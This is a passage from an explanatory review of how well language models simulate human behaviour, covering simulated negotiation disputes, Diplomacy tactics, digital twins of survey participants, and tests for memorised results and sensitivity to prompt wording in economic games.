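The models came closest to people on entrainment, with gaps of 1% to 5% of the human score. GPT-4.1 had the smallest gaps on both anger measures. Claude was by far the closest on tactics but had the largest gaps on total anger and on the use of words related to tactics. Counting words is evidently a poor way to identify tactics, since a person can make a threat without using any words about power.

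### How far to trust the gaps

Because the gaps are absolute values, they don't show whether a model is above or below the human figure. Claude's anger total must be above it, since a total 0.367 below the human 0.286 would be negative, and anger scores can't be. For tactics, human conversations are 0.127 apart on average, so simulated conversations can't be nearly identical to all of them. A gap above 0.1 must therefore mean that a model's conversations are further from human ones than human ones are from each other (GPT-4.1's are about 0.23 away). Claude's gap is only 0.018, so its conversations could be either slightly further from human ones than those are from each other (0.145) or slightly closer (0.109).

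A lower distance would not necessarily mean a better simulation, because it can result from reduced variance. This kind of gap can also be badly misleading, as the earlier ultimatum game example shows. A quarter of people offered 30, half offered 40 and a quarter offered 50, so two randomly chosen people's offers differ by 7.5 points on average. A simulated proposer that always offers 45 also differs from people by 7.5 points on average. Its gap is therefore zero, the same as for a perfect copy of the human distribution, even though it never varies and no person offered 45. A proposer that always offers 40 would score worse, with a gap of 2.5.

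The formula would detect this problem if it also included the average distance between two simulated conversations. Kwon and colleagues plotted these distances separately for anger. Anger varied more between human conversations than between simulated ones, and GPT-4.1 and Claude came closer to the human spread than the other two models did. For tactics, they also plotted the share of each label, and Claude's shares were close to people's. Claude's result on tactics is therefore probably real, although 0.018 alone would be weak evidence.

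Dynamic time warping adds up the mismatches between two conversations, so longer conversations tend to come out as further apart unless the total is divided by the number of matched steps. Gemini's disputes lasted about twice as many rounds as people's, which could account for part of the measured gap between Gemini's anger over time and people's.

The labels are another source of error. In one of Claude's disputes, the classifier gave an anger score of 0.83 to a message that began "I understand we both feel hurt, so I could remove my review". The message later mentioned the "terrible names" in the other side's review, which may have raised the score. The total anger in that dispute was about 0.66, almost exactly Claude's average, so mistakes of this kind could explain some of the gap. Hale and colleagues could check such scores because they had asked players how frustrated they felt. The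 anger that GPT-4o detected in the text correlated at 0.55 with the players' reports. This is only a moderate correlation, and GPT-4o is probably a better labeller than the classifier Kwon and colleagues used.

Human annotators judged 81% of GPT-4.1's tactic labels correct on 25 human conversations. They had first tried to label the messages themselves but disagreed too often. Checking the model's labels was easier, but seeing them may have influenced the annotators' judgments. The accuracy also may not hold for simulated messages, some of which GPT-4.1 had written itself.

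Finally, the human baseline is a role-play, so a perfect score would mean that a model matches people acting out a quarrel. The KODIS participants were anonymous, and the sick nephew and the business in the scenario were fictional. Unlike the models, the participants had real money at stake, but Hale and colleagues warn against generalising from this one scenario to real disputes.

### Personality and the order of tactics

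*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examines when in a conversation speakers use each tactic, comparing the same 248 human conversations with new simulations by GPT-4o mini, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Gemini-2.0-Flash. People began by establishing facts, then moved towards interests, proposals and concessions. The models mostly made proposals from the start and conceded earlier than people, and their mix of tactics changed less over the conversation. Claude came closest to the human sequence.

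The follow-up also measured escalation, the share of a partner's non-competitive messages that a speaker answers with a competitive one:

$$\text{escalation}=\frac{N(\text{non-competitive}\rightarrow\text{competitive})}{N(\text{non-competitive})}$$

Escalation is a competitive answer to a non-competitive message, and de-escalation is the reverse. People did both, depending on the situation. GPT-4o mini escalated readily, while Claude rarely escalated and usually de-escalated.

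Claude's messages scored highest for anger, yet it seldom escalated and almost never walked away. This combination, which comes from two studies, would be strange in a person, since answering anger with anger was a sign in the human disputes that the talks would fail. A researcher who used Claude's disputes to study how anger leads to breakdown would find almost no breakdowns, however realistic the individual messages looked.

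Personas also affected the models differently from how personality affects people. In all three models, a more agreeable persona lowered that player's score, whereas no trait significantly predicted the score among people. The human sample could have missed a small effect, but the models also failed to reproduce the finding that more neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer. The models may treat "very agreeable" as an instruction to give way, although an agreeable person can still hold out for a refund.

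A persona can change a model's behaviour substantially without making it more human. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 price negotiations between older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Sellers with a competitive persona got the better price in 65% of their games, compared with 15% for altruistic sellers. The study had no human players, so it shows that the models followed their personas, but not that competitive people would win that often.

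### Tactics in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (December 2025), Li, Ng and colleagues took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games and asked models to write the next message in place of one of the players. The model always responded to a real conversation, unlike in the jersey simulations, where errors could build up because both sides were simulated.

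The three models were Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama model of the same size that developers had trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Another model, Qwen3-8B, marked whether each message contained any of eight tactics: discussing moves, giving reasons, sharing information about other players, building rapport, apologising, paying compliments, offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. The researchers divided these marks by the number of sentences and averaged them, which gave a list of eight numbers for each model, m, and for people, h. They compared the lists in two ways:

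$$L2=\lVert m-h\rVert,\qquad \text{CosDist}=1-\frac{m\cdot h}{\lVert m\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, while cosine distance compares only the proportions. Suppose people average 0.4 for discussing moves and 0.2 for apologies, while a model averages 0.2 and 0.1. The Euclidean distance is about 0.22, but the cosine distance is 0 because the model uses both tactics half as much as people do, which leaves the proportions unchanged.

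Dividing by the number of sentences makes the straight-line distance depend on message length. A one-sentence message about a move scores 1 for that tactic, while a five-sentence message entirely about moves scores 0.2. A long-winded model could therefore appear to use every tactic too rarely.

Magistral was the closest to people and the DeepSeek-trained Llama the furthest away. Li and colleagues suggest that training focused on mathematics and code may have made the Llama worse at negotiating like a person. But Magistral is also a reasoning model and is three times as large as the Llama, so three models are too few to tell whether reasoning training is the cause. The Llama's largest gaps were in discussing moves and sharing information about other players, while all three models fell short of people in offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. Human players also teased each other,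 made sarcastic remarks and admitted uncertainty, which the models almost never did.

The ranking changed when the researchers counted words associated with credibility, logic and emotion, Aristotle's three modes of persuasion. People scored 0.32 for credibility words, while ordinary Llama scored about 0.45, Magistral 0.51 and the DeepSeek-trained Llama 0.63. With the three word types combined, ordinary Llama was the closest to people, ahead of Magistral. The rankings for tactics and words also differed in the jersey study, where Claude came first on tactics and last on the words related to them.

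Further training on 18,420 human messages from successful phases moved the models' tactics only slightly closer to people's. Li and colleagues report that cosine distance improved by 2.2% for the DeepSeek-trained Llama and 0.7% for Magistral.

The labels are uncertain here too. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages themselves, and their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also prompted the models to persuade the other player to make helpful moves, rather than to write as a typical player would. Some of the distance may therefore come from the models trying to win.

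### An earlier test with military experts

Two years earlier, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) found that simulated teams made similar decisions to teams of experts but had very different discussions. The researchers had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams, with one model writing every team member's part.

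GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, which is weak evidence of a match with 48 teams. Still, the more capable models did not simulate the experts better. The simulated experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when prompted to disagree, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's decisions.

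### How conversations end

Language models can match people in wording, anger, tactics or outcomes, but a match on one is weak evidence of a match on the others. Outcomes are the easiest to overlook, because a few transcripts show how the speakers talk but not how often they reach agreement.

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) shows that newer models can make concessions and vary their moves in a negotiation but still fail to reach agreement. Five simulated parties had 15 turns to negotiate a regulation on financial trading or emergency power cuts, and an authority would decide anything they left unresolved. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 315 runs in which the agents did not keep structured notes on the negotiation, 314 ended without agreement. In the power-cut scenario, agents using DeepSeek with its reasoning mode on made concessions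 in 93% of runs, and the sequence of moves was different every time, but all 15 runs ended without agreement.

Agreement was possible under these rules. When the agents wrote their own notes on concessions and open issues, Gemini's reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs, DeepSeek's in 41 and GPT-4.1's in 32. The same notes made no difference when the program supplied them. No people played these scenarios, so the study doesn't show what the right rate of agreement would be. Andric argues that human negotiations of any kind vary in outcome. Real negotiations over US regulations, for example, reach full consensus about a third of the time. By that standard, Gemini's near-universal agreement with notes is as doubtful as its constant failure without them. Claude's settling of almost every quarrel over the jersey is equally doubtful.

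These endings are probably so uniform partly because simulated negotiators react less to each other than people do. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) treats this steadiness as an advantage for research. An AI agent with a warm persona can stay warm when the other side is hostile, so an experimenter can isolate the effect of warmth, which is hard to do with people. But in the human jersey disputes, agreement depended largely on whether the seller returned the buyer's anger. Researchers can use an agent that stays calm whatever the buyer writes to test how calm sellers fare, but not to learn how often real sellers would lose their temper. Vaccaro and Curhan therefore advise researchers to treat negotiations between AI agents as informative about human ones, but not interchangeable with them.

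## Copies of particular people

A digital twin simulates a particular person, unlike the simulated buyers and sellers in the jersey dispute. To test one, researchers ask it a new question and compare its answer with the person's. If twins closely match their originals, they should differ from one another as much as people do, which would solve the problem of reduced variance.

### From an interview to a prediction

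Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, following a script that ranged from their life story to their views on race and their finances, and adding its own follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances) and a personality test, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

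The first version of the paper, from November 2024, used GPT-4o. The November 2026 revision adds Claude Opus 5.5. Some prompts contain the interview transcript, up to four questions, and an instruction to answer exactly as the interviewee would. Others contain the person's survey answers, both the transcript and the survey answers, or only five demographic facts. The researchers always removed the person's answer to the question they were asking. They also dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because they nearly duplicated interview questions, leaving 150.

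*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) relied on questionnaires alone. This public dataset holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and shopping. Each person spent about 2.4 hours answering them over four waves. Each person's answers fill about 128,000 characters and can all go into a twin's prompt. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a service that uses these twins by default. Both teams had to collect new data, but *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues that the survey panels market research firms already hold could serve the same purpose.

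### Accuracy relative to self-consistency

Because people don't always repeat their own answers, researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's consistency:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the twin matches}}{\text{share of those answers that the person repeats weeks later}}$$

The 2024 version of Park and colleagues' paper became known for reporting a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. In the revised analysis, GPT-4o matches 65.6% of people's answers when given their interview transcripts, and people repeat 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 83% relative accuracy that the paper now reports.

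This ratio can be high even if the twin uses no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone is right 59.3% of the time, a relative accuracy of 75%. The useful range is therefore 59.3% to 79.5%, and the accuracy of GPT-4o's twins was only about a third of the way up that range.

Twins can be accurate without telling people apart. Suppose 80 of 100 people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their answers 90% of the time. If every twin answers yes, the twins are right for 80 people, and their relative accuracy is 89% (80% divided by 90%). But the correlation with the human answers is effectively zero, because the twins identify none of the 20 people who said no. If the twins instead answer no for 20 people, and are right about 10 of them, their accuracy is still 80%, but the correlation rises to 0.38.

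### Weaker results in economic games

Park and colleagues' participants played the dictator game, both roles in the trust game, a public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. With choices rescaled to run from 0 to 1, predicting that everyone would make the average choice in each game gave an error of 0.28. Opus 5.5 twins built from participants' interviews had the same error, and adding survey answers didn't reduce it. When participants played the games again, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21.

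GPT-4o twins built from interviews had a correlation of 0.51 with the people they copied, or 0.66 relative to people's own consistency. But this measure compares one person's five choices with the twin's five choices, so it mainly rewards knowing which games people tend to give more in. Correlations within a single game show whether the twins of generous people are also more generous. On that measure, Opus 5.5 twins averaged only 0.11 when built from interviews and 0.04 when built from demographics alone, compared with 0.44 for people repeating the games.

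The researchers call the problem hyper-rationality, meaning that the twins choose more like people who maximise their earnings. Their measure adds up how much further the twins' average choices go than people's in the profitable direction. Most of the excess comes from the public goods game, where twins with both kinds of data contributed 56% of their money and people contributed 74%. In the trust game, sending everything would have earned the most, but the twins sent 52% and people sent 68%. With no information about anyone, the same model contributed half in the public goods game and sent half in the trust game. These results therefore fit a habit of choosing the middle better than they fit hyper-rationality.

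### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in 2026, is the most demanding test of twins so far. Toubia is a co-author. In an earlier test, the Twin-2K-500 twins were 72% accurate, or 88% relative to people's own consistency, but that test mostly used well-known surveys and experiments and did not compare the twins with simpler personas.

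Peng and colleagues invited the people the twins were modelled on back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025. The topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy, luxury goods and political donations. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, acting as each person's twin.

To calculate accuracy, the researchers divided the average absolute difference between the twin's and the person's answers by the range of the answer scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, then averaged these correlations.

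| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 sounds good, but it means missing by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. The full data improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation did improve, though it was still low. (It isn't zero for the model without personal information because some people saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to those differences.)

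Correlation can improve with little change in accuracy because twins may rank people correctly but still get each person's score wrong. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Their demographic twins both answer 3, while their full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins show who feels less in control. In the study that measured this feeling, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

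The low average correlation is partly due to the limits of the data. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard statistical model on the same personal information and up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. A twin that has seen nobody's answer to the question can't be expected to do much better.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for systematic errors in the twins' answers. This part of the study was exploratory, and it produced five distortions.

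Insufficient individuation means that twins' answers stay too close to those of the underlying model. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.175 from those the same model gave with no personal information, but by 0.252 from those of the person it was meant to copy.

Stereotyping means relying on a person's demographic group instead of the other information given to the twin. The full twins' answers were only 0.132 away from those of twins given demographics alone. This evidence is weaker than it looks, as is the comparison with the uninformed model, because people's answers are partly random. Two good predictions of a person's answers may well be closer to each other than to the actual answers. The negligible gain in accuracy from the full data is better evidence that the twins made little use of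 it.

Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. They did better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. Some of this difference may arise because people in some groups answer less consistently. In Park and colleagues' data, the twins were least accurate among education groups for people without a high school diploma, and among income groups for people with household incomes under $10,000. These groups also changed their own answers most over two weeks.

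The twins also showed what the researchers call ideological biases. They were more likely than people to answer that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They rated ideas as less creative when told that a human had produced them.

Finally, the twins were more rational and knowledgeable than the people they copied. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to answer perfectly where people made mistakes. They also failed to reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a product to a set changes which of the original products people prefer. These results are better evidence of excess rationality than the economic games, because the twins' answers were closer to the correct or consistent choice, not just closer to the middle.

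### Interviews, newer models and tuning

Park and colleagues' 2026 revision, in effect a reply, tests each of the five distortions and finds much larger benefits from personal data than Peng and colleagues did. Three of its authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it, though they collected the data before the company existed.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
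|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and interview | 68.3% | 72.8% |

These figures are the percentages of General Social Survey answers that the twins matched. The best twins got about two-thirds of the way from the score for guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Using the newer model added about four percentage points whatever the prompt contained, and including personal data added 9 to 12 points with either model.

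Interviews worked as well as surveys, and combining them worked best. The content of the interviews mattered more than the wording, since replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Long interviews may not be necessary, because accuracy was still 67.1% with a random 80% of each transcript removed.

The twins given more data were also less distorted in some ways. Those with both kinds of data matched the person on 73% of answers and the uninformed model on 64%, while demographic simulations matched the person on 61% and the uninformed model on 75%. The spread of the twins' answers was 0.87 times the human spread, compared with 0.70 for simulations using demographics alone. Across eight measures of distortion, the extra data closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and people. It did not reduce hyper-rationality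 in the games.

The difference between the two teams' results may partly reflect how closely the new questions resembled the old ones. Park and colleagues' survey twins predicted answers to the General Social Survey from other answers to the same survey. In a check on 100 people with GPT-4o, removing the whole block of related questions from the prompt, instead of just the question itself, cut accuracy from 64.3% to 60.2%. The interviews directly answer about one in ten of the survey questions and give grounds for inferring answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that their 500 questions hardly covered. When Park and colleagues ran a similar test with the economic games, their twins' predictions also barely distinguished one person from another.

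Newer models alone are unlikely to remove this difficulty. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers. None achieved a higher correlation than the 0.232 of ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

Fine-tuning worked much better for Park and colleagues, who raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, from 69.0% to 75.2%. But they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. A conventional statistical model that was also trained on such answers, and used only survey answers and demographics, reached 72.6%, about the same as the best Opus 5.5 twins. This kind of tuning can fill in answers for people who skipped a question, but only after several hundred others have been asked it.

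## Memorised results and sensitivity to wording

Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to the same questions. Ordinary models may have a similar advantage in famous experiments, because their training text describes the designs and the results. A model that recognises the ultimatum game could repeat the published result without responding to the offer in the prompt. A match with human results that depends on such memorisation is a poor guide to how the model would do in a new experiment.

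A match can also depend on a detail that should not matter, such as which of two options the prompt lists first. A match that would disappear if the options were reversed is partly luck.

Researchers test for memorisation by asking the model whether it recognises the study, changing the cover story, or changing the payoffs so that repeating the famous result is no longer advantageous. They test for sensitivity to wording by presenting the same information in a different form.

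### Recognition and cover stories

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, gave six recent models the available instructions from 576 published simulations and asked them to infer each simulation's purpose. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were right 65% of the time overall, 95% for ultimatum and dictator games and 54% for negotiations. Older models had scored 51% on a smaller set of papers, so recognition may be increasing, though the two sets are not directly comparable.

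A model can recognise a game without using what it has learned about it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether recognition changes behaviour by naming the experiment in some prompts and not in others. One experiment was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which actors all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of real participants go along with them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but it conformed in 83% of trials, more than twice the human rate, when the prompt named the experiment. Bose notes that the name may simply work as an instruction to conform.

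Bose also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. When the prompt named the experiment and gave the model an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials with lines, not far from the human rate, but in only 4% with symbols, as one would expect if the model remembered the original study. In the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 97% to 86%.

A new cover story can make the task harder as well as less familiar. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated a simulation of balance theory, which predicts, for example, that the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. When the agents had to work out who liked whom from a conversation instead of reading it in the prompt, the share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34%. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the models no longer recognising the theory, but part of it may be because the agents were less sure who their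 friends were.

### Five environments in SILICA

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* describes SILICA, Raad Bin Tareaf's benchmark combining all these tests. In August 2026, Bin Tareaf ran it on 12 open models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, with 9,115 runs in total. Seven were Qwen models, and the other five were Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-3 and R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason at length before answering.

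The five environments are a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a ten-round public goods game, a set of one-shot bargaining games, the 11-20 money request game and a naming game, in which a group tries to agree on a shared name. Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests for most comparisons with published human averages and fixed the margins before the first run.

| Measure | Human result | Models that match |
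|---|---|---|
| Public goods contribution, first round | 50% of tokens | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution, last round | 15% of tokens | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20% to 50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% of the money | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% of the money | 0 of 12 |
| A shared name emerges | Always | 10 of 12, in most runs |

The eight first-round matches in the public goods game are weaker evidence than they look, because contributing half is also the obvious middle choice. Qwen3-14B contributed half at both the start and the end, with no variation between runs. Over the ten rounds, seven models increased their contributions and three kept them the same. Only Qwen3-32B reduced its contributions, and it had started far too low, at 15%.

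A very simple program did much better by following a conditional-cooperator rule, which gives more when the other players have given more. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, or by about a fifth per round, much as people's do. The human decline is therefore easy to reproduce with a rule that reacts to the other players in the right way. The language models failed to reproduce it even though memorisation would have helped them, since the decline is one of the best-known results in experimental economics and was probably in their training data.

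Qwen3-32B's choices in the 11-20 game were the closest match to a full human distribution. Their Wasserstein distance from the original players' choices was about 0.6 shekels, compared with 5.7 for the 4-billion-parameter version. But larger size did not help consistently, since Qwen3-32B ended the public goods game contributing nothing.

### When rejecting an offer pays 40 points

In SILICA's ultimatum game, the proposer divides 100 points. Human responders typically reject offers below about a third of the total. In an altered version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder trying to maximise points should now reject an offer of 37, while one repeating the published human pattern would accept it.

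| Offer | Points for accepting | Points for rejecting | Published human pattern | Best-paid choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | Reject | Reject |
| 37 | 37 | 40 | Accept | Reject |
| 45 | 45 | 40 | Accept | Accept |

Only offers between about 30 and 40 can distinguish the two explanations. But the same model plays both roles, so a model that always offers 50 never has to respond to an offer of 37. In the original design, seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range.

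Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points, with six below 40, and repeated each offer 20 times. This schedule shows where a model switches from rejecting to accepting, which its overall rejection rate does not. A model that rejected every offer regardless of size would make the choice that earns the most points for six of the nine offers, scoring 0.67, which is higher than the median of 0.61 among the 12 models.

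Only R1-Distill switched from rejecting to accepting where the payoffs require it. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games, accepted offers of 40 and above, and scored 0.98. Two other models correctly became more willing to reject, with Qwen3-14B's threshold rising from 25 to 33 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 33 to 40. Bin Tareaf counts both as moving only part of the way, although accepting and rejecting pay the same at 40, Qwen2.5-7B's new threshold. Two more models lowered their thresholds even though rejecting had become more attractive.

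Qwen3-32B's behaviour looks most like memorisation. It had no clear threshold in the ordinary game, but when rejecting an offer earned it 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. That cutoff is close to the human one in the ordinary game. A rough calculation could produce the same pattern, though, since accepting 33 or 37 earned the model only 7 or 3 points less than rejecting.

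Other failures were unrelated to the published result. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even one of 10 points when it could have had 40. Two models rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting always earns more points.

R1-Distill's success shows that it responds to the payoffs, but not that it simulates human participants well. Its own offers averaged 20 points, half the human figure, and SILICA has no human data to show whether people would respond to the altered game in the same way.

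Bin Tareaf also altered the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more points than defecting. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. In the ordinary game, defecting at the end makes sense because the other player can no longer retaliate. In the altered game, defecting only lost the model points, so it was probably following a pattern from the ordinary game. When Bin Tareaf asked the models separately whether they recognised the games, their answers did not predict how they behaved in any of these tests.

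### The same information in a different form

SILICA also separates changes to what a model is told from changes to how the prompt presents it. Changes to content, such as adding a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, significantly affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, compared with 8 of 71 for changes to presentation. Each altered version had only about ten runs per model, so these tests could have missed smaller effects.

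Swapping the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma prompt, with the wording and payoffs otherwise unchanged, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points. Qwen3-14B's new rate is within the human range of 20% to 50%, so a researcher who listed the actions in that order would have reported that the model matched human behaviour.

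Larger commercial models can be just as sensitive. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, both with the persona of a strategic player. The GPT-5.2 copies cooperated 98% of the time when the persona was written as a plain paragraph and 23% when it was written as a descriptive list. The largest difference between formats was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Swapping two actions is a cleaner test, because rewriting a persona can change its emphasis even when the facts stay the same.

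These effects can be larger when a model plays a copy of itself. The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played itself, compared with an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies. Each copy reacts to the other's defections, so a small initial difference can grow. DeepSeek, however, was less sensitive to the format when it played itself than when it played fixed strategies.

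The language of the prompt can also affect results. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in the 11-20 game when prompted in Chinese than when prompted in English.

### The naming-game dispute

Memorisation is especially hard to rule out when players who simply respond to each other would be expected to produce the published result anyway. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each picked one of ten letters as a name. They gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was shown only its own last five interactions, with no indication that it belonged to a larger group. With each of four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, the whole group eventually settled on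 one name.

Flint Ashery and colleagues concluded that the convention emerged from local interactions. An agent repeats a name that has just worked, which makes its next partner more likely to use that name, and one name gradually takes over.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argued that memorisation would produce the same outcome. A model may have learned from its training text that players in coordination games repeat a successful choice and end up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the setup resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said to repeat the successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that new labels could hide the game's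 structure, and suggest inventing a game that no model has seen. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes a similar test, and SILICA applies the idea by altering the payoffs.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that all the models they asked described the game as one played against a single partner. If each agent had stuck to the first name that worked, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would not have agreed. A small minority of agents that always used another name could also overturn an established convention, which would not happen if the models were following a script that led to a predetermined name.

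The reply makes a fully memorised outcome unlikely, but the models could still have learned the rule "repeat what worked" from their training text, with interaction then determining which name wins. Training and interaction could therefore each explain part of the result.

In SILICA's naming game, six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five with complete records, the agents agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. Agents choosing at random would have agreed one time in ten. The lack of any negotiation looked like strong evidence of memorisation.

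However, every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, but each still settled on the same name as before. The agents apparently shared a preference for a particular name, and the common order had made it easier to agree on. Shuffling affected Qwen2.5-7B most. It reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. Bin Tareaf also changed how the program handled unreadable answers. The program had previously counted them as votes for the first name, which could have produced some of the original agreement.

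Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list of names for every agent, so its order can't explain their result. Shared preferences may explain part of it. When agents in the study could choose from the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on "A", which most agents picked from the start. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up study with two names per game. Above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same name. In groups that large, past interactions seem to have little influence on which name they adopt.

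### Larger models and human sensitivity

Bin Tareaf chose models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so SILICA's results may not hold for the largest current models. R1-Distill, the only model trained to reason, did best in the altered ultimatum game, which is a reason to expect better results from large reasoning models. But it completed only part of the benchmark, and results from one small model aren't enough to show that reasoning training was the cause. The results from GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that sensitivity to format, at least, persists in stronger models.

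The human averages also come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. A model that doesn't match them might be closer to people elsewhere, since offers and rejections in the ultimatum game vary between cultures.

Memory and wording also affect people's responses. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. In a classic experiment about a disease outbreak, people chose the certain option about 50 percentage points more often when the question described lives saved instead of lives lost. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues, accepts that human studies are sensitive to choices such as wording, but argues that other fields have developed standard ways to check for their effects.

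A model that ignored all changes of wording would therefore be a poor simulation of people. The fairest test is to give people and models the same two versions and compare how much each group's answers change. SILICA has no human data for its swapped actions, so it can't show how much of the 58-point fall is unlike human behaviour. Still, a shift that large from reordering two actions would be surprising in people who understood the payoffs.

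## How training narrows and idealises simulated behaviour

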